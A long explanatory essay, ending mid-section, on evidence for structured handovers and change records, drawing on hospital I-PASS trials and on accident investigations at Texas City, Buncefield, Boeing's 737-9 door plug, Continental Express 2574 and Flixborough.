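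Some supporters don't think randomised trials should decide whether hospitals adopt I-PASS. They say that a programme like this changes how a whole ward works, that its success depends on local leaders and history, and that hospitals should adopt it now because it is cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone. A hospital could reasonably act on that argument, but it is a much weaker claim than a 30% reduction in harm, and AHRQ found no study that reported the programme's cost. In Argentina, each patient's handover took 80 seconds longer, although the whole session did not get longer.

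### AHRQ's verdict

AHRQ, which also funded the 32-hospital study, judged with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events. It rated the certainty for SBAR as low. Ten studies of I-PASS or closely related methods met its criteria, and some were large and covered several hospitals. The SBAR studies were mostly smaller and measured a mix of different outcomes.

I-PASS would also have rated low on study design alone. AHRQ raised the rating because the programme rests on an explicit theory of how it should work, similar methods have helped in other fields such as air travel, and the studies described their settings and how hospitals implemented the programme. In its discussion, AHRQ also cites repeated findings that I-PASS improves the information doctors hand over.

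These are reasons to think I-PASS could work, but they add little evidence that patients were harmed less. The comparison with aviation is reasonable but limited. Read-back catches many of pilots' mistakes, but a heading or an altitude is easier to check than a doctor's summary of a sick patient.

AHRQ acknowledges that the evidence for clinical benefit comes "almost entirely from the developers", and that studies with stronger designs in other settings more often found no benefit. It counts two randomised trials of I-PASS, in Seattle and Argentina, and reports that neither found a significant effect on clinical outcomes. A reader who gives more weight to randomised trials than to theory could rate the certainty of the same evidence as low.

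### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A larger trial, HATRICC-US, is under way on a different kind of handover, in which patients move from the operating theatre to intensive care. *Handoffs and transitions in critical care* (Lane-Fall, Christakos and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan. Twelve units in five American health systems each adapt a ten-step routine in which the surgeon and the anaesthetist report at the bedside and the receiving clinician summarises. The units start on randomly assigned dates. The researchers will measure how closely staff follow the routine and how many patients develop new organ failure.

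The HATRICC-US team had not published results by early December 2026. Its earlier study reduced omissions but did not change deaths in intensive care or length of stay, according to AHRQ's *OR-to-ICU Handoff-Specific Contributors to Diagnostic Errors and Uncertainty*. Even a clear success for HATRICC-US would be only indirect evidence about I-PASS at shift change, because its handovers bring several professions together over one patient who has just arrived.

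Smaller recent studies mostly measure whether staff follow the format. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* found that doctors at a hospital in Sudan stated illness severity in 21.6% of handovers before training and in more than two-thirds afterward. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* (Omer, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) is a similar compliance audit.

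One study of an electronic SBAR system, *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, did look at harm. A children's ward combined SBAR with an early-warning score and software that pulled information from the record. Nurses made fewer handover errors, and there were fewer adverse events in nursing care. But the study compared two periods at a single hospital, and the researchers warn against concluding that the new system caused the difference.

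The most instructive recent study, *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025), describes a failed pilot at a busy hospital in Atlanta. The hospital could not manage the whole programme, so it introduced only an I-PASS template in the patient record and a chat message in place of the handover conversation. In a survey, 79% of respondents were satisfied with shift handovers, but staff used the template only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended.

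In interviews, 13 of them explained why. They had to fill in the template for every patient, including the stable ones, and then tell the next doctor separately about the very sick. Some suspected that the night doctors never opened it. One had "half-heartedly tried for a couple months" before giving up. Many preferred to send a quick message about the few patients who worried them, because the night doctor could reply.

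### Which part does the work

The I-PASS program combines a mnemonic, a written template, a summary by the receiver, training in teamwork, practice, observation by senior doctors and a campaign. Any of these could explain whatever benefit there is, and no study has isolated the effect of any one of them.

The I-PASS mnemonic may not be essential. Errors fell by 46% in the Boston pilot, which used a different mnemonic. That was twice the fall in the nine hospitals, though the pilot had far fewer patients. The pilot also left out the posters and the training for senior doctors, but it gave doctors a quiet room for handovers.

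Teamwork is another possible explanation for I-PASS's results. After I-PASS improved handovers on a children's ward, *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* suggested that discussions of teamwork and errors had helped by making doctors more attentive. The doctors spent less time on interruptions and unrelated talk. Kim (2026), in *When teamwork is not enough*, found in survey data from 394 hospital units that staff rated handovers higher where they also rated teamwork higher, particularly in units that routinely reviewed their own problems. However, all those ratings came from the same kind of survey, and contented staff may rate everything highly.

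Observation could also explain much of I-PASS's effect. The doctors in Aachen used ISBAR3 about twice as often at the morning shift change as in the evening, and Verholen and colleagues suspect this was because a senior doctor was usually present in the morning. If so, I-PASS may work partly because somebody senior watches and cares about the result, whatever format the juniors use.

The experiences in Aachen and Atlanta suggest that staff given a form without the rest of the programme mostly won't use it. Neither experience can show whether the form would help patients if staff used it. To find out, researchers could assign some wards the format alone, some the observation and feedback alone, some both and some neither.

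Such a trial would have to be very large. If each admission is treated as independent, it would need roughly 3,000 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall seen at the nine hospitals, from 4.7 to 3.3 preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. If the format accounts for only half of that fall, the trial would need about 13,000 admissions in each group to detect the format's share, and more once the analysis allows for patients on the same ward having the same doctors.

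## Shift logs and the Texas City refinery explosion

Refineries could not run such a trial at any size, because explosions are too rare to compare how many happen with and without a new logbook. Most of what engineers know about handovers therefore comes from investigating disasters. One of the best documented is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what each shift did beforehand, often to the minute.

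### What the night shift did and wrote

After a month of maintenance, workers were restarting part of the ISOM, a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They had to put liquid into a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separates raffinate, a petrol-like mixture, into lighter and heavier parts. The liquid was supposed to fill only the bottom few feet. A gauge measured its level within a five-foot band near the bottom. The gauge read 100% at about nine feet and could not show anything higher.

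The night shift's lead operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. from a small control room near the equipment. The written procedure called for a level reading of 50%, but he stopped at 99%, when the liquid was about 13 feet deep. One high-level alarm had sounded. A second was broken, and nobody noticed that it had failed to sound. He also filled the connected pipes and heat exchangers. He then stopped the pumps and left the tower's outlet valve closed for the day shift to continue the start-up, although the procedure covered only an uninterrupted start-up.

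Operators were supposed to initial each step of the procedure as they finished it. The lead operator did not use the procedure, so he left no record of how far he had got. Shortly before five he briefly told his supervisor and a colleague in the central control room what he had done, and went home about an hour early. The central logbook had one line on the night's work: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." In refinery slang, to pack equipment is to fill it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also quotes the line as "Packed raff with raff", but neither version gives the level or lists the equipment he had filled.

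### What the day shift believed

The day operator who would run the unit from the central control room arrived just after six. He spoke face to face with his night-shift counterpart, who had spent the night running other units and could add little to the log. The man who had filled the tower had already left. The one day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and did not do a handover with anyone from the night shift.

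The day operator concluded from the log that only the tower contained liquid, although the surrounding equipment was already full. In his experience, the tower's level dropped once he started the pumps and liquid spread into that equipment, so he had a reason to expect a drop that morning.

He also misunderstood where the liquid should go. The day shift's lead operator meant to tell him that the light raffinate tanks were full, but he understood that the heavy raffinate tanks were full and kept the tower's outlet closed. Nobody wrote the instruction in the log or the procedure. According to the shift director, a meeting earlier that morning had ended with the understanding that the unit would not start, but nobody told the crew.

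At 9:51 the operator resumed pumping raffinate into the tower. For about three hours little or none came out, while the miscalibrated gauge showed the level slowly falling.

| Time | Level according to the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| End of the night's filling | 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
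| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 1:14 p.m. the liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower and ran through relief valves into a drum with an open stack. It shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 1:20, probably after an idling pickup truck ignited it. All 15 of the dead were contractors who were working in or near temporary trailers and had no part in the start-up.

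Simple arithmetic would have shown that the gauge was wrong. The operator was pumping 20,000 barrels a day into a tower 12.5 feet across, which would raise the level by about 38 feet an hour if nothing left. A faulty flow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even at that rate the level should have risen by about 30 feet an hour. The procedure did not tell operators to make this calculation. The operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

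### Whether a better log would have prevented it

Thirteen feet of liquid was not dangerous in itself, and the fatal overfilling happened on the day shift. A good entry from the night shift might have read: "Tower at 99% on the gauge, procedure says 50%. Pipes and exchangers also full. Outlet valve shut. Heating not started." That would have removed one of the day operator's reasons for expecting the level to fall. He already knew the valve was shut, and the night shift could not have recorded the broken alarm because they hadn't noticed it.

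The U.S. Chemical Safety Board treats poor communication as one of several causes, along with faulty instruments, tired staff, and the lack of an experienced supervisor after the only one left at 10:47 for a family emergency. A better handover would probably have made the explosion less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

The night operator may not have thought the 99% reading worth writing down. Operators had let the liquid rise above the gauge's range in 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including this one, because they feared that too little liquid would damage the furnace. Operators who are told to log "anything unusual" won't record a deviation they have come to see as normal.

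The paperwork contained false claims as well as omissions. Operators had told a supervisor that one control valve did not work, but he signed that all the control valves did. A supervisor told technicians to stop testing alarms because there was no time, then initialled the tests as complete. On his supervisor's orders, a trainee initialled the steps that required adequate staffing and the correction of unsafe conditions. He later acknowledged signing off numerous tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them. Anyone who relied on the initials that morning would have thought unfinished checks were complete and seen no record of the night shift's filling.

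### Piper Alpha, Buncefield and Sellafield

On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, the incoming shift heard about work on a pump but not about another job that affected the same equipment. Workers had removed a relief valve for servicing and loosely fitted a cover in its place. According to *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, nobody mentioned the valve when the two shifts discussed the pump, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log recorded its removal. When operators restarted the pump on 6 July 1988, flammable hydrocarbons leaked out. The explosion and fire killed 165 people on the platform. The conversation about the pump may have made things worse, since an operator who has just been told about a pump has less reason to ask about it.

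The Buncefield oil depot in England exploded on 11 December 2005 after staff overfilled a tank. Three pipelines supplied the depot, but according to Ross, in *Shift Handover*, the handover form covered only one of them, and it described the situation at the end of the shift but not what had happened during it. Supervisors passed on the rest from memory, if at all, and became confused about which tank was filling.

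John Wilkinson studied these handovers for the official investigation. *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) describes conversations of about ten minutes with no agreed list of topics. When supervisors were busy, they passed information on by word of mouth and left it out of the log. One supervisor had worked independently on shift for only six weeks. Another handed over to a colleague and then took the job back from him at the next change of shift. This arrangement keeps both people familiar with the plant's recent history, but if the first is mistaken about which pipeline feeds which tank, he may hear his own mistake repeated twelve hours later and take it as confirmation.

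In 1983, staff at the Sellafield nuclear plant pumped highly radioactive liquid into the sea because confusion between shifts had left them with a wrong description of what a tank contained. Somebody needed to check the tank's contents, since a more complete form or a read-back would not necessarily have helped. Someone who believes that a tank holds harmless waste will write "harmless waste" on any form and confirm it when it is read back.

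### What the British guidance recommends

HSE's three-part scheme of preparation, exchange and cross-checking came from a 1996 research review by Ronny Lardner, an occupational psychologist. Lardner stressed the two-way, spoken and written exchange that HSE recommends, and also that the company must treat communication as part of running the plant safely.

*Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) had already explained why some handovers need more discussion than others. Two operators who have both been on duty all week have a similar understanding of the plant's state, so a few words are enough to update it. When the plant is in an unusual state, or one of them is new or has been away, their understanding differs and the receiver has to ask questions. The log entry "Packed raff with raff" might have been enough for someone who had watched the filling, but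 anyone else could not tell from it which of several vessels and pipes were full.

HSE therefore advises companies to identify their riskiest handovers in advance. Wilkinson and Lardner list these as handovers after a long absence, handovers from experienced to inexperienced staff, and handovers that take place while the plant is behaving abnormally, during maintenance, or when someone has switched off a safety system. They also recommend keeping visitors and phone calls out of the control room, setting a minimum time for handovers, and paying staff for any extra time. The minimum may be as long as half an hour for a 12-hour shift. They warn against writing down too much, because people stop reading a log full of trivia.

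Most of this is sensible, but little research supports it. Lardner's main field study is an unpublished master's thesis from 1992, and Wilkinson and Lardner found hardly any original research since. The guidance documents for hospitals, aircraft maintenance and NASA's Mars rovers draw largely on the same work, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

A later review by Clark, Stanton and Revell collected 19 handover strategies from healthcare, aviation, energy and other fields and assessed how well each fits a theory of how awareness is spread across a team. A good fit is a reason to try a strategy, but it can't show that the strategy prevents accidents.

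Wilkinson and Lardner argue that industry should apply what it already knows instead of waiting for more research. They work for a consultancy that advises companies on such matters, but their argument is strong for cheap precautions. For example, a company doesn't need a trial before telling operators to stay until they have spoken to their replacement. The argument is weaker for decisions about what a log should contain, because a change can make one kind of information easier to pass on and another harder.

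### Two attempts to improve the log

BP had redesigned the shift logs at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, a decade before the explosion in Texas. Adamson and colleagues found that most of the logbooks at Grangemouth were ruled desk diaries. Their contents depended on the writer and dealt mostly with the past, with little about what the next shift should do or expect. Observers watched 15 handovers, lasting 1 to 11 minutes, and looked for behaviours such as preparing, avoiding distractions and summarising at the end. No handover included all of these behaviours, and only one receiver took notes, but the observers saw no evidence of a misunderstanding in any handover.

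The refinery introduced logs with fixed headings for safety, maintenance and technical problems, work outstanding, and remarks. Operators helped design a version for each of about 55 jobs. In the area that tried the logs first, staff recorded more about maintenance and noted the times of events more consistently. Three months after the whole site had adopted the logs, 71% of 38 people interviewed thought log-keeping had improved, and 66% thought handovers had. These are opinions from people who had helped design the logs or whose colleagues had. The project could not show a reduction in accidents from poor handovers because the refinery had none before it started.

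The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers in Texas City did not appear to have learned from Grangemouth. Texas City had no policy on shift communication, and its logbooks were as unstructured as Grangemouth's had been.

Plocher and colleagues ran an experiment, apparently the first of its kind in the process industries, at a refinery in Durban, South Africa. Ten pairs of operators worked on a simulator. In each pair, one operator dealt with a breakdown, shut the unit down and handed over to the other, who had to restart it. They then swapped roles and faced a different breakdown. In the first round they used the refinery's existing log, which had broad headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second they used a log with more detailed headings, and had to state when they had nothing to report under a heading.

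| Measure | Broad headings | Detailed headings |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the giver wrote in the log | 57% | 76% |
| Items that the receiver recalled after the handover | 42% | 51% |
| Questions that the receiver answered correctly during the shift | 49% | 56% |
| Average length of the handover | 4 min 40 s | 5 min 24 s |

Only the improvement in the log was statistically significant, and the study may overstate it. Every pair used the detailed log second, when they knew from the first round what kind of test to expect. The researchers thought practice would matter little to people who hand over every day, but answering questions about a handover is not part of that routine. They had also written the breakdowns so that there was something to enter under each heading in the detailed log. A consortium led by Honeywell funded the study, which used Honeywell's logging software.

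With the better log, givers wrote down three-quarters of what mattered and receivers remembered half of it, even though the operators had a median of 20 years' experience. It therefore makes sense for receivers to keep the log within reach and consult it during the shift.

### What observers learn from NASA and nuclear plants

For *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Emily Patterson and colleagues observed handovers in space shuttle operations, at two nuclear power plants, and in centres that dispatch ambulances and trains, according to Wilkinson and Lardner. They used these observations, interviews and earlier literature to identify 21 strategies, and suggested how hospitals might use them, while acknowledging that hospitals are very different from the settings they studied. Wilkinson and Lardner found the strategies detailed but not very different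 from existing advice.

Observation of this kind can show that busy professionals find a practice workable, how they adapt it, and which habits they have that no manual mentions. It can't show which habits matter. Shuttle controllers and nuclear operators also have thorough training and many other safeguards, so they might have few accidents even if some of their handover rituals were useless. To learn more, researchers would also have to observe less careful organisations and see whether they lack the same practices. The answer isn't obvious, since operators at Grangemouth skipped many recommended behaviours and still seemed to understand one another.

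### Live documents in software operations

When a large website fails, engineers may work on it for many hours and hand over several times. Google's book on keeping such services running, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), recommends that one person, the incident commander, keep a document that several people can edit while they work. Google's sample document includes the current status, who holds which role, open tasks, the conditions for declaring the incident over, and a timeline.

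The outgoing commander briefs the successor, tells them explicitly that they are now in command, and stays on the call until they have clearly accepted. The rest of the team then hears who is in charge. Texas City had no handover like this. The day shift's lead operator had the experience to run the start-up, but nobody had clearly given him responsibility for it, and he was also managing contractors, looking for replacement parts and training two new operators.

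The book supports these practices with Google's experience and an invented story of the same failure handled badly and then well. It does not measure whether they shorten failures or prevent mistakes. That would be easier to measure at a large company like Google than at a refinery, because such companies have many incidents and their systems record when each began and ended. A company could introduce the shared document in a stepped-wedge trial and compare how long incidents last with and without it. It would have to count mistakes separately, since a team might restore a service quickly and still lose track of a temporary fix.

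### What to put in a log

Shift logs can record events, the state of the plant at the end of the shift, or both. The line in the Texas City log recorded an event, the arrival of "some raff", but not the resulting state. Buncefield's form recorded the state but not the events that led to it. The next shift needs the state to know where to start and the events to judge how far to trust the recorded state.

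Ross, who works for a company that sells logging software, describes a study of 3.5 kilos of paper logs and handover reports from one week on an oil platform. In one entry, someone had stopped a leak with plastic sealing compound instead of a gasket. Writing only "no leak" would have been true at the end of that shift, but the next crew would not have known to monitor the pipe. The logs also contained 15 minor incidents and 120 different routine tasks, many of which no other system recorded. They often left out why an incident had happened.

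Fixed headings remind a tired operator of topics he might forget, as they seem to have done in Durban. But the form's designer has to think of the right headings, and at Buncefield the busiest pipeline had no agreed section. *Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) describes the log as skewed towards the pipeline that the oil company Total ran itself. A supervisor could have filled in every box without mentioning the other pipelines. Free text leaves room for what the designer did not foresee, which is presumably why Grangemouth kept a heading for remarks and why a checklist from the Mars rover mission includes a check that the form has blank fields for unusual events. Using both has few drawbacks, provided that somebody regularly reads the free text and turns recurring remarks into headings.

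Logs also need a way to record what nobody did. An empty box beside a step may mean that the operator skipped it, or that he did it and forgot to initial it. At Texas City, operators had done the steps for filling the tower but forgotten to initial them, and the day shift couldn't tell. The rule in Durban that operators must confirm when they have nothing to report removes part of this ambiguity. A form could also offer "done", "not done" and "don't know" for each step, with the name of the person who did the work or checked it. The trainee in Texas City could then have answered truthfully about the staffing check by marking "don't know", though he might not have dared to with his supervisor telling him to sign.

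## The Boeing 737-9 door plug and the missing removal record

A reader who sees an unmarked step on a form can ask about it, but has no reason to ask if nobody started the form. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened a panel in the side of a new 737-9 without creating the record that Boeing required. Someone then closed the panel without its four bolts. The panel blew out on 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon.

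The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 17 months. The panel is a mid exit door plug, which fills a doorway that the airline doesn't need as an exit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that twelve fittings along the plug's sides stop it from moving outward, but it can get past them if it first slides upward. The bolts prevent that, and either of the two lower ones would have been enough on its own. Without any bolts, the plug crept up by fractions of an inch over about three months of flights. A pilot walking round the plane would probably not have noticed the wider gap. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

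### Five faulty rivets

On 1 September, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. A supplier to Spirit AeroSystems, the company that delivered the fuselage, had installed them, so Spirit's staff at the factory had to repair them. Boeing created one document describing the fault and another ordering the repair, and linked both to the work plan for inspecting that part of the plane. The production software would not accept a final signature on the plan while either document was open.

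These documents soon helped to expose a false claim. On 6 September a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit signed off that the rivets had been replaced. A Boeing inspector wrote the same day that the old ones were "just painted over". The mechanic later said he had confused the plane with another he was working on. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing rejected that too. Boeing's process worked well for the rivets because somebody checked a written claim against the plane.

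To replace the rivets, Spirit's mechanics needed the plug out of the way. Boeing allowed only its own staff to open it.

### What the removal record would have done

Boeing required a removal record when someone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted, with certain exceptions that did not cover the plug. The person removing the part usually created it. For the plug, the process should have gone like this:

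1. Before touching the plug, the worker creates a removal record in the production software and links it to the work plan that led to the rivet repair.
2. This cancels the inspectors' earlier approval of the plug, which now counts as unfinished.
3. The record lists the steps for restoring the plug, including refitting the bolts, and states who must sign for each.
4. After the rivet repair, a member of the door team closes the plug and signs for those steps.
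5. An inspector checks the plug and gives the final approval. Until then the work plan stays open.

Because nobody created the removal record, inspectors' earlier approval of the plug still stood after its bolts were gone. On 20 September, after workers had covered the plug with an interior panel, an inspector gave the final signature on the work plan. She told investigators that she had not looked at the plane and had only checked that others had signed for every step of the rivet repair. They had, and this time the repair had actually been done.

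When Boeing's staff have to postpone part of a plan, they apply a "short stamp" to the part they have finished. In this case, they applied it in a way that did not make clear what remained to be done. If they had used it correctly, someone would have had to inspect the area around the plug again after the repair, including for open holes, and the NTSB thinks this inspection might have revealed the missing bolts. Boeing's own review found that the inspector went against her training by signing the plan without repeating the inspections.

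### The warning in the tracking tool

Several people knew that someone would have to open the plug, and they wrote this in the Shipside Action Tracker, a program Boeing staff used to ask for help with problems that were holding up production. On the afternoon of Sunday 17 September, someone wrote that reaching the rivets would include "opening/removing the mid exit door". An entry at 6:15 that evening described a discussion between a senior manager and the manager of the door team, and ended, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first."

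An entry made at seven the next morning read "door is being opened by mechanic", and by eleven Spirit's mechanics could reach the rivets. Boeing did not treat any of these entries as production records.

| | Entry in the tracking tool | Removal record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To get help with a delay | To restore a part that someone has disturbed |
| Usual author | Staff who coordinate the production line | The person who removes the part |
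| Effect on earlier approvals | None | Cancels them |
| Inspection | None required | Required before final approval |
| When the matter is closed | When the delay is over | When an inspector has approved the restored part |

Staff were using the tool to track Spirit's lack of access to the rivets, and opening the plug solved that problem. They didn't need to ask who would close the plug in order to track it. Managers at three levels could follow the entries, but the inspector who signed the work plan was checking signatures in a different system.

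The warning was also conditional and named nobody, so someone still had to decide whether this job counted as a removal. The word "door" may have misled them. The manager of the door team first asked a team leader to open a "mid door", which takes only a turn of a handle. When the manager added that it was probably a plug, the team leader replied that he would need special tools, which he didn't have. Someone who thought the plug was an ordinary door could have read the warning and concluded that it didn't apply. This is a guess, because investigators never found out who opened the plug.

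Investigators took statements from all 24 members of the door team and many others, and interviewed 17 people from the production line. Nobody admitted to knowing who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told reporters that the crew who move planes out of the factory had closed the plug, but at a hearing in August she agreed that the interviews did not identify anyone.

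The informal messages did help investigators, who combined the tracking entries with badge records, texts and photographs to work out when it happened. An employee sent one of the photographs at about 6:39 p.m. on 19 September while discussing how to restore the cabin interior. It shows the plug closed and three of the four bolt positions visible, all empty. This evidence was on an employee's phone before the plane left the factory, but an empty hole is easy to overlook without a list of what should be there.

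### Why nobody created the record

Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages, with links to other instructions, and gave more space to when staff did not need a record than to when they did. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and one executive said that when staff failed to follow it, the company tried to clarify it or add information. The NTSB argues that people who find a tool cumbersome will look for an easier way, and may wrongly decide that they don't need a record.

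This better explains why Boeing's staff kept making the mistake than why it happened in this case. All five door team members investigators interviewed had created removal records before. Even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one, and the warning in the tracking tool gave the rule in one sentence. The NTSB acknowledges that it can't tell how well the people involved understood the rule without knowing who they were.

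Lack of practice is at least as plausible an explanation. Plugs arrived at Renton already installed, and the door team normally had no reason to open them. The person who usually did the job had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, but he was on leave on 18 and 19 September. The other four team members interviewed had worked on these doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. They had learned on the job from colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks each person had practised. No member of the door team was on duty when someone closed the plug.

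Boeing's records show plug openings on only six planes at Renton between the start of 2022 and September 2023, when the plant was building at least 30 planes a month. Going back to 2018 and including other sites, Boeing found 62 documented openings or removals, all with removal records. But Boeing found them by searching for paperwork, so it would have missed any plug that a worker opened without a record and then closed with the bolts back in place. After the accident, airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 planes covered by an FAA emergency order and found the bolts in place on every plane they inspected. This is good evidence that missing bolts were rare, but it doesn't show how often plugs were opened without a record.

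Boeing already knew that staff sometimes removed parts without records. The removal instruction came up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, nine of which Boeing itself reported to the FAA. Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about the instruction from 2020 to 2023, including a reminder of the documentation rules on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before someone opened the plug. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 suspected violations at Renton, none of which referred to the removal instruction.

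The plug's missing removal record was discovered only because the plug fell off. To look for other missing records, the FAA or Boeing would have had to start from the planes, for example by picking a completed repair, working out which parts a worker must have moved to reach it, and checking for records of their removal. Applied to the rivet repair, this check would have revealed the missing record, since nobody could have replaced those rivets with the plug closed.

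### What Boeing changed

Boeing revised the instruction again in June 2024, added training on when to create a removal record, and changed the software so that only people with that training can start one. The software restriction may reduce badly written records, but workers without the training must now find someone else to start a record before they remove a part, which gives them one more reason to go ahead without it. New members of the door team must also watch each listed task, do it with help, and then do it under supervision ten times.

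Other changes should protect passengers even when nobody creates a record. In November 2024 the FAA approved work plans that require inspecting the bolts on both plugs of every new plane that has them. Boeing also stopped moving planes to the next position on the line with certain work unfinished, unless staff first assess the risk and plan how to manage it. Boeing and Spirit designed two extra devices to hold the plug down if the bolts are missing. Workers won't be able to install the interior panel unless the devices are engaged, and removed bolts will hang from cords so that they are hard to overlook. In May 2025 Boeing expected to build this design into new planes in 2026, once it had approval.

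These physical safeguards are the more convincing response, since Boeing had spent ten years reminding people about the paperwork with little success. But they protect only the plug, so if a worker removes some other part without recording it, the next inspector is in the same position as before. Board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have prevented a similar accident even if staff had documented this removal and put the bolts back.

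The NTSB made eight recommendations to Boeing and eleven to the FAA. It asked Boeing to make the removal instruction clear and concise, repeat the training regularly, record who has practised which tasks, and fit the new plug design to planes already in service. It asked the FAA to get better at spotting repeated violations and to keep its compliance records for more than five years. It also called for an independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

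In the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), board chair Jennifer Homendy said the same deficiencies could have led to other defects and perhaps other accidents. She credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but wanted more, according to OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster. CNN's *FAA orders inspection of hundreds of 737 Max jets for cracks* (2026) reports that the FAA has since ordered inspections of about 471 planes and, the month before, proposed checking seats on 453 planes in case workers had installed them incorrectly.

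### Continental Express flight 2574

A similar gap in the records led to the breakup of a Continental Express plane over Eagle Lake, Texas, on 11 September 1991, which killed 14 people. The NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992) traces the accident to 47 screws missing from the left side of the tail. The screws should have held down the top of the stabiliser's front edge, which carries a de-icing strip called a boot.

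The airline had planned to replace the boots on both sides the night before. This was the night shift's job, but an evening shift supervisor had his staff start early to help. An inspector who had finished his own work climbed onto the tail and took out the top screws on both sides. When the evening shift ended, the mechanics were still working on the right side.

The evening staff had several ways to tell the night shift about the left side, and all of them failed:

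- **Work cards.** Mechanics were supposed to note unfinished work on the back. The supervisor had not given them the cards, which were in a package for the night shift, because he thought it unimportant with so little of the evening left.
- **The inspectors' log.** At about 10:30 p.m. the inspector wrote that he had "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots". His replacement had come in early and read the log 25 minutes before. The entry didn't mention the screws or the left side anyway.
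- **Conversation.** A mechanic reported to a supervisor who was not in charge of the plane and had already told the night shift that nobody had started on the left side. The supervisor sent him to tell a night mechanic, who turned out not to be working on the plane. That man said he told a colleague, who didn't remember it.
- **The screws.** The inspector left those from both sides in one bag. A night mechanic used screws from the bag and some new ones on the right side, and had about a dozen left over. He had replaced so many damaged screws that this didn't seem odd.

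The night supervisor decided to leave the left boot for another day. Before releasing the plane, he turned over the card for the left side, saw that it was blank, and sent the plane to the gate for a seven o'clock departure. A blank card could mean either that nobody had touched the left side or that nobody had written anything down. He could have found out which by sending someone up to look. The top of the tail was 20 feet up and couldn't be seen from the ground, and by then the plane was standing outside in the dark.

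As with the door plug, the first flight gave no clear warning. The plane reached Laredo safely, flying no faster than 216 knots. On the way back it was descending at 260 knots, still within its normal limits, when the front edge tore off and the plane pitched violently down.

Continental Express's manual required mechanics and supervisors to brief each other, fill in a handover form and write unfinished work on the cards. The NTSB judged these instructions clear and thought that following them could have prevented the airline's accident. But staff treated the paperwork as optional when they were busy or wanted to help the next shift, and inspectors, whose job was to make sure that others followed procedures, were "among the worst offenders". Their behavior is a reason to doubt that a shorter instruction would have been enough at Boeing.

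A majority of the board named the maintenance staff's failure to follow procedures as the probable cause, and management's failure to enforce them as a contributing factor. John Lauber dissented, arguing that so many people had broken the rules that doing so must have been normal, and that senior managers had therefore helped cause the accident. In the Boeing case, the board included the company's failures of training, guidance and oversight in the probable cause.

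## Change-management rules in chemical plants and computer networks

Boeing's removal rule had exceptions, so somebody had to decide for each job whether it applied. Any organisation that keeps change records has this problem. Staff who must record everything spend much of the day on paperwork and stop thinking about what they write, but if small changes are exempt, somebody has to recognise which ones are small. Chemical plants, drug factories and computer networks have different rules about which changes staff must record.

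### The bypass at Flixborough

On Saturday 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England. It killed 28 people on the site and injured 36. Many more people would have been there on a weekday. In the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), a court of inquiry blamed a temporary pipe that staff had designed, built and fitted in less than four days that spring.

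The works heated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, to 155°C under pressure in a chain of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran down the chain. In late March the fifth reactor developed a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. According to the court, everyone at the meeting saw the connection as just "a routine plumbing job". They didn't notice that the two openings were at different heights.

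The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow, and that it would withstand the working pressure if it were straight. But it had to bend to connect two different heights, and it had a flexible joint, called a bellows, at each end. Under pressure, the liquid pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, which tended to turn the whole assembly. Nobody calculated whether the assembly would withstand this. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody looked at the bellows maker's published guide, which explained that this arrangement needed proper support. One engineer sketched some supports, but nobody fitted them and he didn't insist.

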